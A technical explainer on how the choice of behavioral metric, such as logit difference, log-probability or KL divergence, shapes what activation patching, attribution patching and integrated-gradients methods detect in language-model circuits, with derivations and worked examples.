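# How the choice of behavioral metric determines what attribution methods can detect

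## What does an attribution method measure, and where does the metric enter?

Researchers use attribution methods to find which parts of a neural network bring about something the network does. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside trained models. They usually come early in an investigation, because researchers need to know which parts of a language model to look at before they can explain how it completes a sentence. The model's output is tens of thousands of numbers, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Researchers therefore choose a *metric*, a single number computed from the output, and score each part of the model by how much it changes that number.

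Much of the literature studies one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The task can be solved by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sentence to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A *component* here means any part that receives a score, whether a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a connection between two of them.

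### From logits to a metric

Every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. At the end the model rescales this sum and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one raw score per token, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no fixed zero point. The probabilities do determine the difference between two logits, since $p_{\text{Mary}}/p_{\text{John}} = e^{z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}}$.

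The metric can be any of several quantities computed from the model's output. It can be the logit of "Mary" alone, or the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token, called the *foil* (here "John"). It can also be the probability of "Mary" or the logarithm of that probability, the *log-probability*. The negative log-probability is the cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in training. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer ranks first. The *KL divergence* compares the whole output distribution with a reference distribution, normally the one from the unmodified run, so it needs no answer token. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

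Even before attribution, the choice of metric affects how well the model appears to perform. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. The model looks nearly perfect when only the two names are compared, but much less reliable when measured by probability, which also depends on every other token in the vocabulary.

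The same thing happens when one scores components. Take a prompt with exactly those average figures, and two imaginary heads that act directly on the logits. The first raises the logit of "Mary" by 1. The second has worked out that a name should come next and raises "Mary" and "John" by 1 each. The arithmetic gives:

| Metric | Head that promotes "Mary" | Head that promotes both names |
|---|---|---|
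| Logit of "Mary" | +1 | +1 |
| Logit difference | +1 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.49 to 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | +0.39 | +0.38 |
| KL divergence from the starting output | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy, if "Mary" already ranks first | no change | no change |

Only the logit difference distinguishes the two heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, partly because they think an account of how the model picks the right name should exclude a head that boosts all names, even though that head may matter to the sentence. Someone studying how the model decides to output a name at all would want to include it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the general point that "the metric defines the task" in a footnote to *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods.

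### Activation patching

The obvious way to find out what a component contributes is to change its output and measure the effect on the metric. *Activation patching* replaces the output with a value that the component actually produces on another input. It needs two matched prompts. The *clean* prompt is the sentence under study, and the *corrupted* prompt differs from it in one detail. An example of a corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer changes to "John". The procedure is as follows.

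1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations (the outputs of its components).
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3. The difference is the component's *true effect*.
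5. Repeat from step 3 for the next component.

For the logit difference, researchers commonly divide the change a patch causes by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it restored the clean value. If the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run −3, a patch that brings it to 0 scores 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes this normalised recovery as standard.

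The experiment also works in reverse, with corrupted activations patched into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call clean-into-corrupted patching denoising and corrupted-into-clean patching noising, and they warn against treating the two as mirror images. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to keep it. Suppose the output needs two components, A and B. Restoring A alone then does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, the results swap, so restoring A repairs the output and corrupting A has no effect because B is intact. GPT-2 small has something like the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads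 took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The corrupted prompt is also a choice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely instead of making "John" the answer. Patching between two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them, so a component that responds only to the text being in English gets no score from either pair. A head's importance, as measured by its true effect, is therefore defined only for a given metric, pair of prompts and patching direction.

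### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires one forward pass per component and prompt. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in the same model. Patching every neuron in a large model is impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

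*Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate. Hold the input fixed and regard the metric $m$ as a function of one component's activation $a$. Let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make to it. Then the true effect $\Delta$ and the estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

$$\Delta = m(a+\delta) - m(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives the slope of the metric with respect to each number in the activation, evaluated at the current activation. Multiplying each slope by the corresponding entry of the activation change $\delta$ and summing gives $\hat\Delta$, the amount the metric would change if it were linear. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines its error as $E = \Delta - \hat\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the actual change in the metric. The leading term of this error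 is $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, so the estimate gets worse the more the metric curves between the old activation and the new one.

Attribution patching takes little computation because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, yields the gradient for every component in one backward pass. Two forward passes (clean and corrupted) and one backward pass therefore suffice for all the scores on a pair of prompts. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the method. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, a reduction by a factor of 30,000.

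The attribution patching estimate depends on the direction of the patch. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of patching in clean activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the gradient on the clean run and estimate the effect of patching in corrupted activations. The gradient can differ between the two runs, so the two estimates can be inaccurate for different components.

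Syed and colleagues also applied the method to the connections between components. A connection, or edge, runs from an earlier component to a later one that reads its output. *Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, scores each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of the metric at the later component's input, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Ranking by signed score would discard edges that push the metric down. EAP and a variant that averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one (EAP-IG) are still widely used. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, make EAP-IG the recommended default of their software library.

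### Circuits and faithfulness

If the set of components and connections that survives such a selection carries out the behaviour, it is a *circuit*. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI task to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Most of these heads help the model predict the correct name, but two in the last layers work against it. These two are called *negative components* because corrupting them raises the logit difference.

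Whether a proposed circuit deserves the name is a matter of *faithfulness*, how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference went from 3.56 to within 0.46 of that value, so the circuit kept 87% of it. Mueller and colleagues define the score as a ratio,

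$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ the metric of the full network, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with every component corrupted. A circuit that recovers nothing gets 0 and one that matches the full model gets 1. Values above 1 are possible too, when a circuit leaves out the negative components, and for that reason Mueller and colleagues keep apart two aims that a single faithfulness score had mixed up: finding the components that help, and finding all those with a strong effect in either direction.

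A metric is thus used a second time, to evaluate the finished circuit, and it need not be the one that scored the components. Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with KL divergence to choose edges, then evaluated the resulting circuits by logit difference or by a difference of probabilities, depending on the task. Anyone comparing metrics has to specify which of the two uses they are varying. A faithfulness score also depends on how the rest of the model is corrupted. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in that corruption, such as which value to insert and at which positions, and find that seemingly minor changes in them often change the same circuit's score considerably.

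### A small effect or a bad estimate

When attribution patching gives a component a score near zero, the component's true effect on the metric may also be near zero. For example, a head that promotes both names equally has no effect on the logit difference between them, so exact patching would also give it a score of 0. Only a different metric would reveal the head, and whether missing it is a fault depends on what the researcher wanted to know.

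The true effect may also be large and the gradient misleading. Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with a loss curve that is flat at the clean activation and climbs steeply further on, so the slope is close to zero even though the patch changes the loss. KL divergence is the extreme case because its gradient at the unmodified run is exactly zero, as Syed and colleagues point out. Attribution patching from that run therefore scores both heads in the table at 0, although each has a true effect of 0.12. Here, exact patching with the same metric does find the component that attribution patching misses.

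The metric therefore determines both which effects count and the shape of the curve whose slope the gradient measures, and a metric that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. KL divergence responds to both heads in the table, but its gradient at the clean run responds to neither. The logit difference excludes one head by design, and the gradient estimate for the other is exact because the metric is linear in the logits.

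In practice, the second failure, a score wrongly near zero, is harder to notice. Kramár and colleagues advise ranking components by their estimated effect and then patching them exactly from the top down. This catches components whose scores are too high, but a component whose score is wrongly near zero ranks so low that nobody checks it.

The estimate can be poor even when the metric is linear in the logits, because a patched activation still passes through all the later layers before reaching the logits. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated effects on the logit difference correlated only weakly with the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinear layers between the component and the output. The error can also be concentrated in a few components, as in a GPT-2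 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), where four components account for 80% of it.

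## What gradient does each metric send back through the model?

Backpropagation starts at the metric and works backwards through the layers. It first computes the gradient of the metric with respect to the logits, $\nabla_z m$, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary. The choice of metric affects a first-order score only through this vector. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to a component's activation, meaning the table of slopes $\partial z_i / \partial a_j$ that give how fast each logit moves with each entry of the activation. By the chain rule, the attribution patching estimate is

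$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_z m \cdot J\delta .$$

The product $v = J\delta$ is the change in the logits that the patch would cause if everything between the component and the output were linear. It has one entry per token and is the same for every metric. The metric determines only how those entries are weighted when they are summed.

### Deriving the weights

Let $q$ be the model's output distribution in the run where the gradient is taken, and $p$ the distribution in the clean run. Let $c$ be the correct token and $w$ the foil, and let $e_c$ be the vector with 1 at token $c$ and 0 elsewhere.

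The logit $z_c$ has gradient $e_c$, so a component's score is $v_c$. The logit difference $z_c - z_w$ has gradient $e_c - e_w$, which gives a score of $v_c - v_w$. The weights on $v_c$ and $v_w$ are the same on every prompt, however confident the model is.

For the probability $q_c$ one has to differentiate the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work this out for image classifiers, and the algebra is the same for a language model:

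$$\frac{\partial q_c}{\partial z_c} = q_c(1 - q_c), \qquad \frac{\partial q_c}{\partial z_k} = -q_c\, q_k \quad (k \neq c).$$

In vector form, the gradient is $q_c(e_c - q)$. The score is $q_c(v_c - \bar v)$, where $\bar v = \sum_i q_i v_i$ is the probability-weighted average change in the logits. To first order, a component raises the probability of the correct token only if it raises that token's logit by more than this average.

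The log-probability has a simpler gradient, $e_c - q$, because the derivative of $\log q_c$ is the derivative of $q_c$ divided by $q_c$, which cancels the factor of $q_c$ in front. The corresponding score is $v_c - \bar v$.

The KL divergence splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i .$$

The first sum depends only on the clean run, so it is constant. The second, with its minus sign, is a cross-entropy loss with target $p$. Lerma and Lucas show that cross-entropy against any target distribution $t$ has the gradient $q - t$, so the KL gradient is $q - p$. This is zero on the unmodified run, where $q$ equals $p$. With $e_c$ as the target, the gradient is $q - e_c$, which is the gradient of the ordinary training loss and the negative of the log-probability's gradient.

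Accuracy stays constant until a different token becomes the model's top prediction, and then it can jump. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at ties, where it does not exist. Researchers can use accuracy with exact patching or to evaluate a finished circuit, but attribution patching on accuracy would give every component a score of 0.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports a probability difference, $q_c - q_w$, whose gradient is the gradient of $q_c$ minus the gradient of $q_w$. Probabilities can be summed, which helps when a prompt has many right answers. For example, if a sentence says a war began in 1732 and stops after the "17" of the year it ended, any later year is correct. Following Hanna and colleagues, *Beyond Patching* subtracts the total probability of the incorrect years from the total probability of the correct ones.

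| Metric | Gradient in the logits | Range | Possible change from the clean run | Curvature in the logits | Same after adding a constant to all logits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $e_c$ | any number | up or down | none | no |
| Logit difference | $e_c - e_w$ | any number | up or down | none | yes |
| Probability | $q_c(e_c - q)$ | 0 to 1 | up or down | S-shaped | yes |
| Probability difference | $q_c(e_c - q) - q_w(e_w - q)$ | −1 to 1 | up or down | S-shaped | yes |
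| Log-probability | $e_c - q$ | 0 or below | up or down | concave | yes |
| KL divergence | $q - p$ | 0 or above | up only | convex | yes |
| Accuracy | 0 almost everywhere | 0 or 1 | up or down | flat, with jumps | yes |

Because logits can be any size, a metric with a floor or a ceiling must flatten out somewhere, so it cannot be linear in the logits. A ceiling also limits how much removing a negative component can raise the metric.

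If a patch changes the logits by $v$, the second-order (curvature) term is $-\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_q(v)$ for the log-probability and $+\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_q(v)$ for the KL divergence, where $\mathrm{Var}_q(v)$ is the variance of the entries of $v$ with each token weighted by its probability. The term is therefore small when the patch changes the logits of all the likely tokens by similar amounts, and larger when those changes differ. It is zero for the logit and the logit difference.

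### Adding a constant to every logit

The single logit differs from every other metric in the last column of the table. Suppose a component raises every logit by the same amount $t$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The component's first-order score is $t$ times the sum of the metric's weights, which is 1 for the single logit and 0 for every other metric. With the single logit as the metric, the component therefore gets credit for a change that has no effect on the model's predictions.

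Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to object to a large body of work on image classifiers. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the predictions, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged, but depending on the function, the gradient of any given logit can become anything. They conclude that an individual logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

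*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) builds such a case in VGG19, a standard image classifier. The modification adds the same quantity to every logit, and that quantity depends strongly on the units at position (0, 0) of the last pooling layer. The classifier's output probabilities stay the same. The paper then uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions behind a classification from gradients, to locate a soccer ball. Heatmaps computed from the logits were strongly distorted, while those from the probabilities did not change.

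Somebody had to alter that network to produce the effect. Lerma and Lucas argue that ordinary training could do something similar, because two training runs could reach the same outputs with different logit gradients. They show that this is possible, but not that it is common. Heimersheim and Nanda find the single logit "somewhat unprincipled" but say that it tends to work in practice. They suggest keeping the mean of the logits at zero, which the interpretability library TransformerLens does by default. Subtracting the mean changes the weights to $e_c - \tfrac1V \mathbf{1}$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and these do sum to 0. The result still differs from the log-probability, whose gradient subtracts an average weighted by $q$, because the plain mean gives a token the model would never output the same weight as the runner-up.

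The single logit has one advantage over the probability-based metrics, in that its gradient never shrinks. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each piece of an input, such as an image patch or a word, contributes to a classification. It uses the single logit rather than the negative log-probability because the latter's gradient, $q - e_c$, nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. The logit difference would also have given a constant gradient, without the sensitivity to a common shift in the logits, but it requires choosing a foil.

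### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens with clean logits (6, 2, 0), where the first token is correct and the second is the foil. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.9796, 0.0179 and 0.0024. One component writes directly to the logits, so no intermediate layers distort its effect, and removing it lowers the first logit by 2. The logit change is $v = (-2, 0, 0)$, the new logits are (4, 2, 0), and the new probabilities are 0.8668, 0.1173 and 0.0159.

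| Metric | Before | After | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.980 | 0.867 | −0.113 | −0.040 |
| Log-probability | −0.021 | −0.143 | −0.122 | −0.041 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.082 | +0.082 | 0 |

For the log-probability, the formula gives an estimate of $v_c - \bar v = (1 - 0.9796) \times (-2) = -0.041$. Multiplying this by $q_c = 0.9796$ gives the estimate for the probability, −0.040. The true KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability over the tokens, weighted by the clean distribution. The first token drops by 0.122 and the other two each rise by 1.878, so the KL divergence is $0.9796 \times 0.122 - 0.0204 \times 1.878 \approx 0.082$. Accuracy does not change because the first token still ranks first.

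The first-order estimate is accurate only for the logit difference. For the probability and the log-probability, it is about a third of the true change. $\mathrm{Var}_q(v)$ is about 0.080, so adding the second-order term brings the log-probability estimate to −0.081, still only two thirds of the true change, and the KL estimate to 0.040, only half of the true KL change.

The patch can also be reversed, by taking the gradient at (4, 2, 0), in the run without the component, and estimating the effect of putting the component back. The true changes have the same sizes as before with the opposite signs. The estimates are +2 for the logit difference, +0.231 for the probability, +0.266 for the log-probability and −0.226 for the KL divergence. The estimates that were too small before are now too large by a factor of two or more.

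In a setting like this one, the log-probability is concave and never rises above its tangent, so the first-order estimate is never lower than the true change. The estimate understates the damage from a harmful patch and overstates the benefit of a helpful one. The KL divergence is convex, so its estimate is never higher than the true change. In a real model, the layers after the component add errors that can raise or lower either estimate.

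The probability has no such fixed bias, because it curves upwards when it is small and downwards when it is large. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. A token at 99% gains just under 1 point, and one at 27% gains 46. Components add to the residual stream, so they can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount, but no component can add a fixed 20 points to a probability regardless of the other components' outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider logits the more natural unit for a transformer.

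### When two metrics give the same ranking

Researchers mostly use attribution scores to rank components, and two metrics can give different sizes for every effect but the same ranking. On a single prompt, for example, the first-order scores are $q_c(v_c - \bar v)$ for the probability and $v_c - \bar v$ for the log-probability. The factor $q_c$ is positive and the same for every component, so the two rankings are identical, whether components are ranked by signed score or by absolute value.

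If the effects are small, the true changes also differ by roughly this factor. Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Relative to the size of the true effects, the error was 40.9% for both the probability and the log-probability, 38.9% for the logit difference, and 33.3% for the single logit. The probability and log-probability never differed by more than 0.03%. The confidence intervals extend more than five points either way and overlap, so this experiment does not establish that the linear metrics are more accurate in that layer.

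The logit difference joins the pair under one further condition. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the log-probability score can be rewritten as

$$v_c - \bar v = \sum_{k \neq c} q_k\,(v_c - v_k).$$

This is a sum of logit-difference scores, one against every other token, each weighted by that token's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, where the heatmap for a class probability equals $q_c$ times the weighted sum of the differences between that class's heatmap and each other class's. The heatmap therefore subtracts image regions that support a competing class.

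If one rival $w$ has nearly all the remaining probability, $1 - q_c$, the other terms of the sum are negligible and the score is close to $(1 - q_c)(v_c - v_w)$. This is the logit-difference score multiplied by $1 - q_c$, which is the same for every component on the prompt. The logit difference against $w$ therefore ranks components in nearly the same order as the log-probability and the probability do.

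*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the correct token's log-probability, $\log q_c$, is exactly $1 - q_c$ times the gradient of its log-odds, $\log\frac{q_c}{1 - q_c}$. With respect to the logits, the log-odds gradient has a weight of 1 on the correct token and a weight of −1 split among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If there is only one other token, this is the gradient of the logit difference. The length of the log-odds gradient stays between 1 and $\sqrt2$, so the log-probability gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident entirely because of the factor $1 - q_c$.

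In the three-token example, the foil holds 88% of the remaining probability. We can compare the component from before with two others. Removing one of these raises the foil's logit by 1.5, and removing the other raises the third token's logit by 3.

| Effect of removal | Logit difference | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.041 | −0.040 |
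| Foil +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.32 | −0.027 | −0.026 |
| Third token +3 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.007 | −0.007 |

These are all first-order scores, and all four columns give the same order.

### Where the rankings part

The IOI task does not meet the condition about a dominant rival. On a prompt with the average figures that Wang and colleagues measured, "Mary" has a probability of 49% and a logit 3.56 above that of "John". The probability of "John" is then $0.49 / e^{3.56}$, or about 1.4%. "John" therefore accounts for less than a thirtieth of the remaining 51%, and other tokens account for the rest. The log-probability score on such a prompt mostly compares "Mary" with tokens other than "John", which is why the two imaginary heads compared earlier had nearly equal effects on it.

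Averaging over prompts separates the metrics even where each prompt has one dominant rival. The factors $q_c$ and $1 - q_c$ cancel out of a ranking only as long as they are the same for every score, and they change from prompt to prompt. With one rival, a component that shifts the logit difference by 1 gets these first-order scores:

| Probability of the correct token | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability |
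|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Averaging log-probability scores gives most weight to prompts where the model is confidently wrong, while averaging probability scores gives most weight to prompts where it is undecided. If one component affects the logits only on the first kind of prompt, and another has an equally large effect on them only on the second, log-probability ranks the first component higher, probability ranks the second higher, and logit difference ranks them equally.

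*Beyond Patching* calls its probability difference "more directly comparable across prompts" than the logit difference because it always lies between −1 and 1. This bound stops a single prompt with a very large logit shift from dominating an average. But with one rival, the first-order scores for the probability difference are exactly twice those in the last column, so prompts still count very unequally.

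Yu and colleagues measured how much such weights can matter in a different kind of attribution, which looks for the training documents behind a model's answer. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact, and then scored documents by comparing gradients of the loss. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of each token in a document by $1 - q_c$, so tokens the model has learned well contribute almost nothing, even if they state the fact.

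One set-up had 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question. The simplest scoring method, a dot product of gradients, recovered 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with the log-odds. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised these figures to 30% and 100%. The two losses have gradients in the same direction at each token, so the gain from switching comes entirely from the weights in the sum. This experiment scored training documents rather than network components, but averaging log-probability scores over prompts applies the same factor.

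When effects are large, probability and log-probability can rank patches differently on a single prompt. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5, one patch raises it to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.2. The first effect is larger in probability (0.4 against 0.3), but the second is larger in log-probability (0.92 against 0.59). The signed order is the same under both metrics because the logarithm is increasing, but circuit discovery usually ranks by absolute size.

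First-order scores can also understate large effects. In the three-token example, suppose removing a component raises the third logit from 0 to 8. Its first-order log-probability score is −0.019, less than half the −0.041 of the component that lowers the correct logit by 2. But the true change in log-probability is −2.11, about 17 times the other component's −0.122. The score is small because it weights the change in the third logit by that token's probability, which was only 0.0024 when the gradient was taken. The logit difference against the foil does not change at all, even when measured exactly.

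Probability and log-probability must give identical rankings when the gradient is taken at a single point, but they need not under integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from one input to another. Because $q_c$ changes along that path, it no longer factors out. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared rankings of prompt tokens by integrated gradients on 120 questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and lowest, at 0.47, between log-probability and probability.

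Nguyen's explanation for the disagreement is that the probability rescales the gradient by the token's own probability. Rescaling at a single point cannot reorder anything, so the disagreement must come from how the factor varies along the path. Numerical error may also account for some of it, because OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many blocks, called experts, and the choice of experts can switch abruptly along the path. The attributions should add up to the change in the logit, but in a related test on 60 of the questions they missed it by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps.

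Lerma and Lucas saw the same contrast in an image example. With ordinary Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one point, the heatmaps for probability and log-probability looked almost the same. They differed visibly with RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients along a path of interpolated inputs. EAP-IG also averages gradients along a path, so switching from log-probability to probability can change its ranking of edges even on a single prompt.

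## Which attribution axioms hold under which metric?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients along with a set of axioms, which are conditions that an attribution method should satisfy for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they found experiments hard to interpret. If deleting the pixels that a method ranks highest lowers the model's score, the ranking may be right, or the score may have dropped because the model was not trained on images with missing pixels.

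The axioms concern a function $F$ of several features, an input $x$, and a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of a signal. For image models, the baseline is usually a black image. In circuit discovery, $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, and $F$ is the metric.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in one feature only, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, that feature gets a non-zero score |
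| Dummy | A feature on which $F$ does not depend gets a score of 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same $F$ get the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF_1 + bF_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $F_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $F_2$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in $x$ and equal values in $x'$, they get equal scores |

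Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by a difference. For any differentiable $F$ this product satisfies the dummy, invariance, linearity and symmetry axioms, but it can fail sensitivity and completeness. The counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues give has a single variable and a single ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. With 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is $0 \times 2 = 0$, which breaks sensitivity. Using the slope at the baseline instead gives $1 \times 2 = 2$, twice the true change.

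### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the true change.

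The proof of completeness takes two steps. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the value of $F$ at a point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$ on the right. Sensitivity follows because, when only one feature differs between $x$ and $x'$, every other feature's integral is multiplied by 0, so the attribution of the feature that differs equals the entire total.

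The proof requires $F$ to be continuous along the line. Accuracy is not continuous, so its scores add up to 0 even when the model is wrong on the corrupted prompt and right on the clean one. Jumps inside the model cause the same problem with smoother metrics. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the attributions missed their total by a wide margin. Nguyen reduced the gap substantially by holding the choice of experts fixed along the path, but the resulting scores describe a model that cannot reroute its tokens, so they don't quite describe the model that produced the answer.

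In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 steps and checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total.

They also claimed that four of the axioms (dummy, invariance, linearity and completeness) leave only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path that moves each feature from its baseline value to its final one without doubling back. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this is false as stated. The theorem behind the claim comes from economics, where it is used to divide a project's cost among its users, and that cost never falls when demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when a feature increases. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, so Lundstrom and colleagues exclude them with a further axiom, which says that no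 score may be negative if $F$ never decreases as the features move towards the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later found sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### EAP-IG and the loss of completeness

Integrated gradients score the features of an input, whereas circuit discovery needs scores for components and the edges between them. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, adapts the idea. Let $z_u$ and $z_u'$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let $x$ and $x'$ now be the embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens at the model's input. The score of the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

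$$s(u,v) = (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v\, m\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\Big),$$

where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. The model runs on blends of the two sets of embeddings, since no text lies halfway between two sentences. With $n=1$ the only point is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $n=5$. Four of the five points then differ from the clean prompt, so KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt, can supply usable scores.

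The formula averages gradients over a path of inputs but multiplies the average by one fixed difference in activation. The exact version for hidden units is conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived from integrated gradients with the chain rule. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it to

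$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\, \frac{da}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation and $\alpha$ the position on the path. Conductance multiplies the slope at each point by how fast the activation is changing there, and its scores for a hidden layer add up to the total change in the metric. EAP-IG in effect replaces the rate $da/d\alpha$ with its average over the path. An average of products differs from the product of the averages by a covariance, so EAP-IG is wrong by the covariance between slope and rate along the path. The error vanishes if either one is constant.

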